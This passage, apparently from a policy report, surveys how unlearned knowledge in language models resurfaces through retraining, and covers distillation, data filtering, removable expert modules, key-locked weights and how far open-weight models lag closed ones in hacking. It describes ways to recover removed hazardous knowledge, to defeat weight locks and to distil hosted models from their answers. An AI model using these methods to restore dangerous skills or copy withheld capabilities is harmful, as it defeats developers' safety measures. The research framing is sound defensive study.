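σₖ² is the amount of variation in that direction, and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has undone 90% of the change in a dominant direction, which means that c σₖ² T is 2.3. In a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the exponent is 0.023 and retraining has undone only about 2%.

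Xiao and colleagues therefore strip the dominant directions out of the activations before they calculate the unlearning loss, which forces training to make its changes elsewhere. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They combined it with representation misdirection and with MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each training update. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on the cybersecurity part of WMDP:

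| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not given | 65.1% |
| Representation misdirection | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Representation misdirection + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, and the best version removes almost none of the model's general knowledge. On the biology questions, the same combination ended at 26.4%, close to guessing. However, MCU itself contributed less than the main comparison suggests. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU cut from 17.0 to 5.7 points in the last two rows, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining. The score after retraining, which matters more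 for judging recovery, fell by 5.6 points. Without CIR, MCU hardly helped.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Retraining mostly failed to restore what the models had forgotten before their performance on other text began to worsen. It usually restored what they forgot after that point, even when the loss on other text had risen by only 0.1%. Damage to unrelated abilities may therefore indicate that unlearning has started to disrupt the model in general and is no longer removing the target.

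The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on how long it continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) follows networks that learned a set of artificial rules and then trained on text without some of them. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. Until these representations faded, the networks relearned most of the rules faster than an untrained network could learn them. The exceptions were the simplest rules, which an untrained network learned almost immediately, while a fine-tuned one took longer because it first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning is therefore not proof of removal either, and the same caution applies to methods designed to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and recovered the knowledge by trying more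 training settings.

Retraining a model on harmless data can accidentally undo unlearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this depends more on whether the new data shares the forgotten data's sentence form than on whether it shares its topic, which researchers had thought was the main cause. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it forget ten of them, and then retrained it on one of two harmless sets. The first set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the questions the model should no longer answer. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, retraining on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, while retraining on the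 second recovered them within a few updates.

Unlearning had apparently blocked answers to a type of question as much as it had blocked the underlying facts. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced the problem. The model learned about the invented authors after its original training, so Deeb and Roger's warning about freshly taught facts applies. But Yoon and colleagues also reanalysed tests on knowledge from original training. In one of these, meaningless filler text restored a model's knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about wizards did.

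Unlearning can also hide knowledge rather than remove it in models that process images. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tried to make a model forget the faces of three celebrities and concluded that many of the methods they tested only hid the faces. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to the middle of 2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. That standard is stricter than requiring relearning to be slow, so a method could fail it and still make the knowledge hard to recover.

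### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues asked whether improving the usual unlearning methods could ever solve the problem. Most of these methods train a model to produce outputs resembling those of an "oracle", a model that never saw the unwanted data. Their experiment was small enough that they could train a real oracle, so they tested what would happen if unlearning reached this goal perfectly.

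They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. They also ran an arithmetic version, in which the oracle learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. In each version, they trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities for every next token, using the same kind of loss that a distiller uses when the teacher's probabilities are available. One student started as the model that already had the unwanted skill, and the other started from random weights.

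Both students ended up matching the oracle's outputs almost exactly, on Korean as well as English. The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on the unwanted material for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and compared the fastest recovery for each. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

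The two students' outputs had matched, so no test of ordinary answers could have told them apart, but their weights contained different knowledge. Training had pushed the first student to stop showing its knowledge of Korean, but not to erase it. The second student had never known Korean, and the oracle's outputs didn't teach it any.

A developer who had an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with a teacher that developers can make, the original model after ordinary unlearning. This teacher no longer showed the unwanted skill but still had it in its weights. They distilled the teacher into a student with randomly initialized weights. In both languages and arithmetic, the student resisted relearning far better than its teacher, sometimes nearly as well as the oracle.

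A student model trained on a teacher's outputs learns the skills the teacher shows but not those it suppresses. This also limits what a company can gain by distilling a hosted model without permission. If the hosted model consistently withholds a skill, its answers can't teach that skill, although the student may already have it from the published weights it started with.

The teacher has to suppress the skill thoroughly, because the student can learn from any trace of it in the teacher's outputs. After representation misdirection, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3% after entropy maximisation, and its student relearned the skill faster. The method also failed in another small test, in which the researchers made a teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees. Its student relearned quickly, whereas a model trained without such stories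 would not have.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training any new model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

1. Unlearn: use an ordinary method until the model no longer shows the skill.
2. Noise: make a copy and damage all its weights.
3. Distil: train the damaged copy on the undamaged model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on what it should keep.

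The damage follows this formula:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 that draws a noise value of −0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × (−0.30), or 0.182. With α and β both at 1, nothing of the old model remains and the student starts from random weights.

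A higher α makes the skill harder to relearn but requires more repair work. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the process used 60% to 80% as much computing. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find every unwanted document in it.

Even so, 60% of the cost of training a frontier model is a lot to spend on making it forget one subject. The expense is easier to justify for developers who already planned to distil the model, since unlearning first adds little cost.

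Most of the evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use, and from skills that are unusually easy to separate. One experiment removed Korean, which looks nothing like English and made up half of the model's training data. Dangerous biology is a tiny part of a real model's training and overlaps with ordinary biology. When Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, a model of about two billion parameters, it slowed relearning but lowered the general-knowledge score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the result to limited computing power, which let them distil on only 0.015% as much data as Google used to train the model. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger experiment.

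### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues tested the expensive alternative of removing the unwanted documents before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents about the biology that WMDP covers.

Their filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded everything else, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless. This screening used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

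The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as the best unlearned models withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it soon undid representation rerouting, the method that scored best overall in Che and colleagues' comparison. But the heaviest attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the result shows resistance to a modest effort. A well-funded group could train for longer or use better material.

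The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The models did well when given the summary, because they had lost facts but could still find an answer in a passage. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, though a person could find the same information with the same search engine.

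Representation rerouting, by contrast, disrupts the model's processing of the subject even when the text is in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either did alone. But every defence failed when the researchers retrained the models and also supplied the passages in the prompt. They also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn, but found no convincing benefit.

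A developer has to choose to filter the training data before training begins. Applying filtering to an existing model means training a replacement, unless the developer trained the original from the start to keep the skill in a removable part. A filtered model is closer to a baseline model that never had the knowledge than to a model that had it withdrawn. It is mainly useful here for showing how slowly a model learns the knowledge when it starts without it.

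### When removal is not enough

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining without the data solves only one of two problems. It removes the influence of particular documents on the weights, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from producing particular content. Suppressing that content in the outputs doesn't reliably remove the documents' influence either, though people often expect one to achieve the other.

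A suppressed model still contains the data, so it may not satisfy a law that requires removal. The US orders against Everalbum and WW, for example, required the companies to delete the models themselves. Even a model that never saw the data can produce the content, because it generalises from everything else it learned. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers left copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data. It can still draw the character, which appears in people's personal photographs. A language model retrained without one patient's records might still infer that patient's illness, if a user supplies the patient's age and address and the model has learned from similar patients.

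The baseline of a model that never had the knowledge is hard to define, because somebody has to decide which documents to leave out. If a model is retrained without official pictures of Spider-Man, photographs of people in costume will still teach it what he looks like, but removing everything about comic books and spiders would take out far more than intended. The relearning experiments avoid this problem by choosing targets with clear boundaries, such as Korean or a list of dates. It is harder to draw a boundary around "how to make a toxic molecule", since much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary chemistry.

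An output filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the knowledge moves from the model to the filter. No change to a model can control what people do with answers that seem harmless.

Bogen and colleagues want lawmakers to treat unlearning as one imperfect but useful measure, and to judge developers by whether they made a reasonable effort. Their paper predates Lee and colleagues' distillation results and MCU, which make removal more achievable than it was in 2024. The main argument still holds, because CommonCanvas would draw Mickey Mouse no matter how thoroughly its makers had removed the copyrighted pictures.

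### Copies made before unlearning

Unlearning produces a new set of weights. Like any correction to published weights, it leaves existing copies and derivatives unchanged, so anyone who has one can still use the knowledge without retraining the model to recover it.

The provider of a hosted model can switch all its customers to the unlearned version at once. But it still has the old weights, which contain the knowledge, unless it deletes them. Anthropic could not delete them without breaking its promise to preserve released models.

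## Building parts so that they can be removed later

Unlearning is difficult mainly because ordinary training spreads a piece of knowledge across weights that the model also uses for other things. A developer who expects to withdraw something can decide before training which weights will hold it, then delete those weights later. SILO similarly kept copyrighted text in a store outside the model. Other designs reserve part of the model for a data source, a subject or a group of people.

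These designs can fail if the remaining weights still hold some of what the developer meant to remove, or if somebody still has a copy of the removed part.

### A separate expert for each data owner

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model to which several organisations can contribute without showing anyone their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. In FlexOlmo, each expert learns from one owner's data:

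1. A developer trains an ordinary model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to every layer and trains it on private data. The public expert and the other shared weights stay frozen, so the new expert learns to work alongside them.
3. The owner also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the expert suits.
4. The developer combines all the experts and router vectors into one model.

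For a token with the internal representation x, each of these layers then outputs

y = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Mᵢ(x)

Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. This weight is zero for all but the few experts that best match x. If the third owner withdraws, the developer deletes M₃ and its router vector. No other expert has trained on that owner's data, so none of the data's influence remains.

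An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly. The developer can tune all the router vectors together on public text that resembles the private data, so the vectors left after an owner withdraws may still reflect what kind of data that owner had. Skipping the step lowered scores by about one point on average in the researchers' tests.

Shi and colleagues used seven collections, including news, code and Reddit posts, to stand in for private data. The public model averaged 42.4 across their tests, and the combined model averaged 52.4. The maths score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news stories, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

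News was an easy choice for this test because the combined model scored only 80.7 on news writing, compared with 76.0 for the public model. Removing the maths expert would have been more informative, though it probably would not have returned the maths score to the public model's 8.2, because the expert trained on educational texts scores 13.6 on maths by itself. FlexOlmo guarantees that an owner's data can be removed, but the model may have learned some of the same skills from other owners' data.

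The owners keep their data, but whoever runs the combined model holds the experts trained on it, and an expert can reveal a small amount of that data. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and checked whether any of ten continuations closely matched the original. The public model reproduced 0.1% of the documents, the maths expert alone 1.6%, and the combined model 0.7%. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method that formally limits such leaks.

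### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Knowledge of viruses is harder for a developer to isolate than an organisation's own data. The organisation knows which data it owns, but sentences about viruses are scattered through ordinary documents, and any labelling will miss some of them.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to cope with missing labels. Training computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest version, a mask value of 1 lets the text change a weight and 0 prevents it.

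The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to tell stories about forests. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed the learning from labelled forest stories mainly into those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then briefly trained the model on other stories, which repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the added neurons predict forest stories well, they also reduce the model's errors on the unlabelled ones, so the other weights have less to learn from those stories. But gradient routing harmed the model's performance on other stories more than filtering did. When every forest story was labelled, filtering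 resisted retraining best. In that case, gradient routing did no better than representation misdirection, the ordinary unlearning method, once the researchers had corrected for the general damage.

A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, gave a modest result. The researchers directed learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small region of the model and then deleted that region. They repaired the model on ordinary web text and retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss remained 0.182 above the original level on virology text (about 20% worse in perplexity) and 0.032 above it on ordinary text (about 3% worse). Retraining on two examples is a very light attack, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would withstand a determined one.

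Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stronger version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) and treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
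- Text labelled as unrelated passes through with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text can change any weight.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology, training a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then retrained the finished model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on everything:

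| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Representation misdirection, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Recovery took seven times as much training as after ordinary unlearning, and about as much as for models that had never trained on the labelled biology articles. The masked model could also learn from the articles on medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter discarded. But it was slightly worse at general topics, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation. That weakness may account for some of the slow relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early in training to make them equally weak, its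 advantage over the milder filter disappeared in the later stages.

A separate experiment measured how much knowledge remains after deletion when some of the training data is unlabelled. The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens. Leakage into the remaining weights shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was tiny by commercial standards. The evidence is also limited to prediction losses, with no tests of whether a model can do anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could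 still supply the missing facts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with filtered models.

The developer ends up with two models from one training run. It could publish the version without biology and keep the complete one for users it trusts, such as medical researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several modules that a developer can switch on in any combination, so a security company might get the cybersecurity module and a hospital might get the biology module.

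*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for moving hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, which the developer removes before publishing the model. If the original weights already contain the knowledge, a trace may remain in them after the move, as it may after unlearning.

### A branch for people who may ask to be forgotten

Companies that operate cameras use re-identification models to find pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. Someone whose photographs helped train such a model may ask the company to delete them. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed MoME, a model that lets the company meet this request by switching off a branch.

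The main weights, called the Core, train only on photographs that the company will keep. A branch of additional weights trains on all the photographs while the Core is frozen. In "Full" mode, the model uses both the Core and the branch, so it benefits from all the photographs. Turning the branch off leaves only the Core, which never trained on the deleted photographs.

In a test on the Market-1501 collection, the researchers deleted half of the 751 people in the training set. They compared the Core with a model retrained from scratch without those people, which supplies the never-had baseline. One measure was how well each model matched pictures of the deleted people, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The other was how many of the deleted photographs an attacker could identify as training data while wrongly accusing only 1% of other photographs:

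| Model | Matching deleted people | Deleted photographs identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on everyone | 99.9 | 78.4% |
| Core | 80.5 | 1.0% |
| Retrained without the deleted people | 77.3 | 1.2% |

The retrained model scored nearly as high on people it had never seen, so a matching score of 80.5 doesn't mean the deletion failed. A model that has learned to compare clothes and body shapes can do so for anyone. Switching off the branch removes only what the photographs contributed, so a person who wants the cameras to stop recognising them would need a different remedy.

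The Core's advantage over the retrained model comes from differences in training, since the deleted photographs can't have affected it. The researchers also made the comparison easier for the Core by keeping only four photographs of each remaining person, which is too few for good retraining. In a single run that kept all the remaining people's photographs, the two models were about equally good at general matching.

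The company must know whose data it will delete before it trains the Core. If someone whose data is in the Core asks for deletion a year later, the switch can't remove it. The deletion is also reversible. Chen and colleagues call the additional weights the payload and write that "Enabling the payload restores the removed capability". In Full mode, the model scored 99.8 on the deleted people. Chen and colleagues therefore say that only the Core should be released and that the company responsible for the data should keep the payload. Anyone who obtained both parts could restore the capability immediately. A company under an order like Everalbum's, which covered any model developed with the data, would presumably have to destroy the payload too.

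### When later training builds on a memory

Developers often train a model in several rounds, and a later round can build on what the model learned in an earlier one that they then want to remove. Suppose the complaints company trains a model on private memos about its heaters, then trains it to refuse customers' questions about them. The company later wants to remove the memos but keep the refusals. It recorded how the memos changed the weights, so it might try subtracting that change from the current model.

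Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, shows why this doesn't work properly. Let θ_A be the weights before the memos and Δ_M the change that the memos caused. Treat the refusal training as a function T, which takes the weights at the start of training and gives the weights at the end. The company now has T(θ_A + Δ_M). It wants T(θ_A), the model that would have had the same refusal training but never seen the memos. For a small change,

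T(θ_A + Δ_M) ≈ T(θ_A) + DT(θ_A) Δ_M

DT(θ_A), the derivative of the whole training process, describes how a small difference in the starting weights changes the final ones. The refusal training may have shrunk the memos' contribution, enlarged it or spread it to other weights, so the finished model contains DT(θ_A)Δ_M rather than Δ_M.

A made-up model with two weights shows the difference:

| Stage | First weight | Second weight |
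|---|---|---|
| Before the memos | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After the memos | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| After the memos and refusal training | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Wanted: refusal training without the memos | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The memos originally added (0.4, 0). Refusal training halved that difference in the first weight and carried a quarter of it into the second, so the remaining difference is (0.2, 0.1). If the company subtracts the original change, it gets (2.8, 2.1), and both weights are wrong. Subtracting half of the original change corrects the first weight, but no multiple of (0.4, 0) can correct the second, because its second entry is zero.

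Sweeney estimates the remaining difference by running the refusal training again from a point on the opposite side of θ_A. In the example, that point is (1.6, 1.0), and training moves it to (2.8, 1.9). The amount to subtract is half the gap between this result and the current model, which is (0.2, 0.1). The full method, called a process sidecar, splits the correction into the original change and the part that later training added. It then uses validation tests to choose how much of each to subtract.

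Sweeney tested this on three small language models, with 20 trials each. In each trial, Sweeney taught a model 64 invented secrets and then trained it to refuse questions about them. Sweeney scored refusals on a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is the model that never learned the secrets. The sidecar scored higher than plain subtraction in all 60 trials, by an average of 0.33 to 0.44 depending on the model. It also scored higher in all 70 trials of a repeat that added an 8-billion-parameter model. Unlearning by gradient ascent severely damaged the refusals, with scores between −15 and −55 on two of the models.

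Plain subtraction hid the secrets about as well as the sidecar did. After either edit, the model barely distinguished true secrets from decoys. The error in subtraction mainly damaged the refusals rather than leaving memories intact. Sweeney did not test whether an attacker could extract the secrets by other means, or what happens after several rounds of later training.

Another drawback of the method is that a company that still has θ_A and can repeat the refusal training from (1.6, 1.0) could instead start from θ_A and get the model it wants directly. Sweeney prefers to edit the existing model because a retrained one would not share all the characteristics of its training history. For most developers, though, the result is more useful as a warning that keeping a record of an update doesn't let them cleanly undo it. The removable modules described above could have the same problem if a developer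 keeps training the shared weights with a module switched on.

### Weights that need a key

A developer can also hold back a small part that the whole model needs. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ADALOC, in which the developer picks the 5% of neurons with the largest weights in each layer, saves those weights as a key, and sets them to zero in the distributed copy. Secure hardware stores the key and restores the weights for authorised users. A stolen copy still contains the other 95% of the neurons, but it is useless without the key.

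Earlier locks of this kind stopped working when the owner fine-tuned the model for a new task. Fine-tuning changed weights throughout the model, so the locked copy learned the new task without the key. ADALOC avoids this by letting fine-tuning change only the neurons in the key. Wang and colleagues locked an image classifier trained on handwritten digits and then adapted it to two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten categories and CIFAR-100 with a hundred:

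| Lock | CIFAR-10, with key | CIFAR-10, without key | CIFAR-100, with key | CIFAR-100, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 94.27% | 91.80% | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 94.27% | 93.40% | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 94.27% | 80.07% | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 91.26% | 10.00% | 88.88% | 1.02% |

With ADALOC, an unauthorised user does no better than guessing, while NNSplitter leaves such a user only about one point behind an authorised one.

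The researchers also attacked ADALOC by fine-tuning the locked copy on up to 20% of the relevant data. Accuracy recovered to at most 26.6% on CIFAR-10, 6.1% on CIFAR-100 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. These figures probably understate what an attacker could do. A fifth of Fashion-MNIST's training set is 12,000 pictures, and even a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many would normally get around 80% right. Since an attacker would do better by ignoring the stolen model, the low scores may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the strength of the lock.

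The images in these three datasets are only 28 or 32 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues also tested larger photographs and some text classifiers, but no model that writes text. They assume that the secure hardware never leaks the key, and they leave methods for revoking a key to future work. ADALOC therefore protects against the use of a stolen copy that never had its key, which is easier than disabling a copy that a customer has been using for a year.

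### Copies of the removable part

All of these designs work only if nobody copied the removable part, or trained a substitute for it, while it was in use. Copying may be easier than with an ordinary model, because the part is often small and the rest is public. An attacker who copies an ADALOC key needs only the saved values, since the zeros in the locked model show where to put them. Shi and colleagues published a combined FlexOlmo model on Hugging Face. If a real data owner had contributed an expert to that file and later withdrawn it, anyone who had downloaded the file could keep using the expert.

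A developer can prevent direct copying of a removable module by running it only on its own machines, but customers could still distil it from its answers. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore what they had removed from their small model. That equals 92,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, far fewer than the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in the campaigns against Claude. A larger model might need more text, and a module's answers might teach less than Wikipedia articles do. But a customer who had collected enough answers could use them to train the public version of the model on biology after the developer had deleted the module.

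## How much time a withdrawal buys

A customer who saved no answers and trained no student model can still regain a capability by finding another supplier. How long that takes depends on the customer. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, most of the developers Hua followed switched to Opus 4.8 within a day. If every provider bans a criminal gang's accounts or blocks its requests, the gang has to wait until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

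The withdrawal therefore deprives the gang of the capability only temporarily. A one-week delay achieves almost nothing, but in two years software companies could repair many of the flaws the gang would have attacked.

Researchers estimate such delays by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They count the lag from the closed model's release, so a withdrawal buys only the part that remains. If an open equivalent takes five months to appear and the provider withdraws its model after two, the withdrawal buys three months. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days, when nearly the whole lag remained. Retiring a two-year-old model probably buys no time.

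### How far open models trail

In its July 2026 study, AISI measured the lag in hacking ability. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, then among the most capable open models at hacking.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

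| Level | Typical experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

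The second part used simulated company networks that a model had to attack without help. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break through, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

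AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so real costs may differ. Even so, a former customer who waits for an open equivalent may pay less than before.

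AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it had only a few networks. The networks also had no defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The study covers only hacking. AISI also couldn't predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

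### Why an average says little about one skill

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a stronger open model, Kimi K3, later in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for partial progress.

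Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that a version of Mythos Preview finished it in six attempts out of ten. By July, an open model was therefore good enough to attack this network if the attacker could tolerate nine failures, but not if the first attempt had to succeed.

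The institutes called their results preliminary and based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards. Ordinary customers would have got less help from those models with the safeguards on, so Kimi K3 was closer to what they could already use than the scores suggest.

Full attacks were closer than Kimi K3's score might have suggested. On 14 August, three weeks after the assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, the new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) explains that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find and exploit security flaws.

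A developer can also withhold a skill before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data before publishing its weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the published model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data and 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek. If these scores are comparable, the filtering delayed attackers little, because they could download DeepSeek's model instead.

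The Decoder suggests another reason why the lags are uneven. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who distils Claude would collect many examples of ordinary programming and few of attacks. If Moonshot did distil Claude, this imbalance could explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on ExploitBench, but the idea is untested.

Measurements from 2026 of how far open-weight models lag vary with the skill and the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares overall scores on a broad index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* averages the lag on Epoch's own index from January to May, and also tests reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Newer results on hacking come from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in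 December 2026.

| Ability | Open model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out | Raschka |
| General | Best available, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly | Several | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Attacks on three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |

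Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability and five months behind in attacking networks, so a regulator who planned around the general figure would have expected the hacking skill three months too early. AISI's newer networks have stronger security than its old ones, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed broadly the same since July, while the models anyone can download have become considerably more capable.

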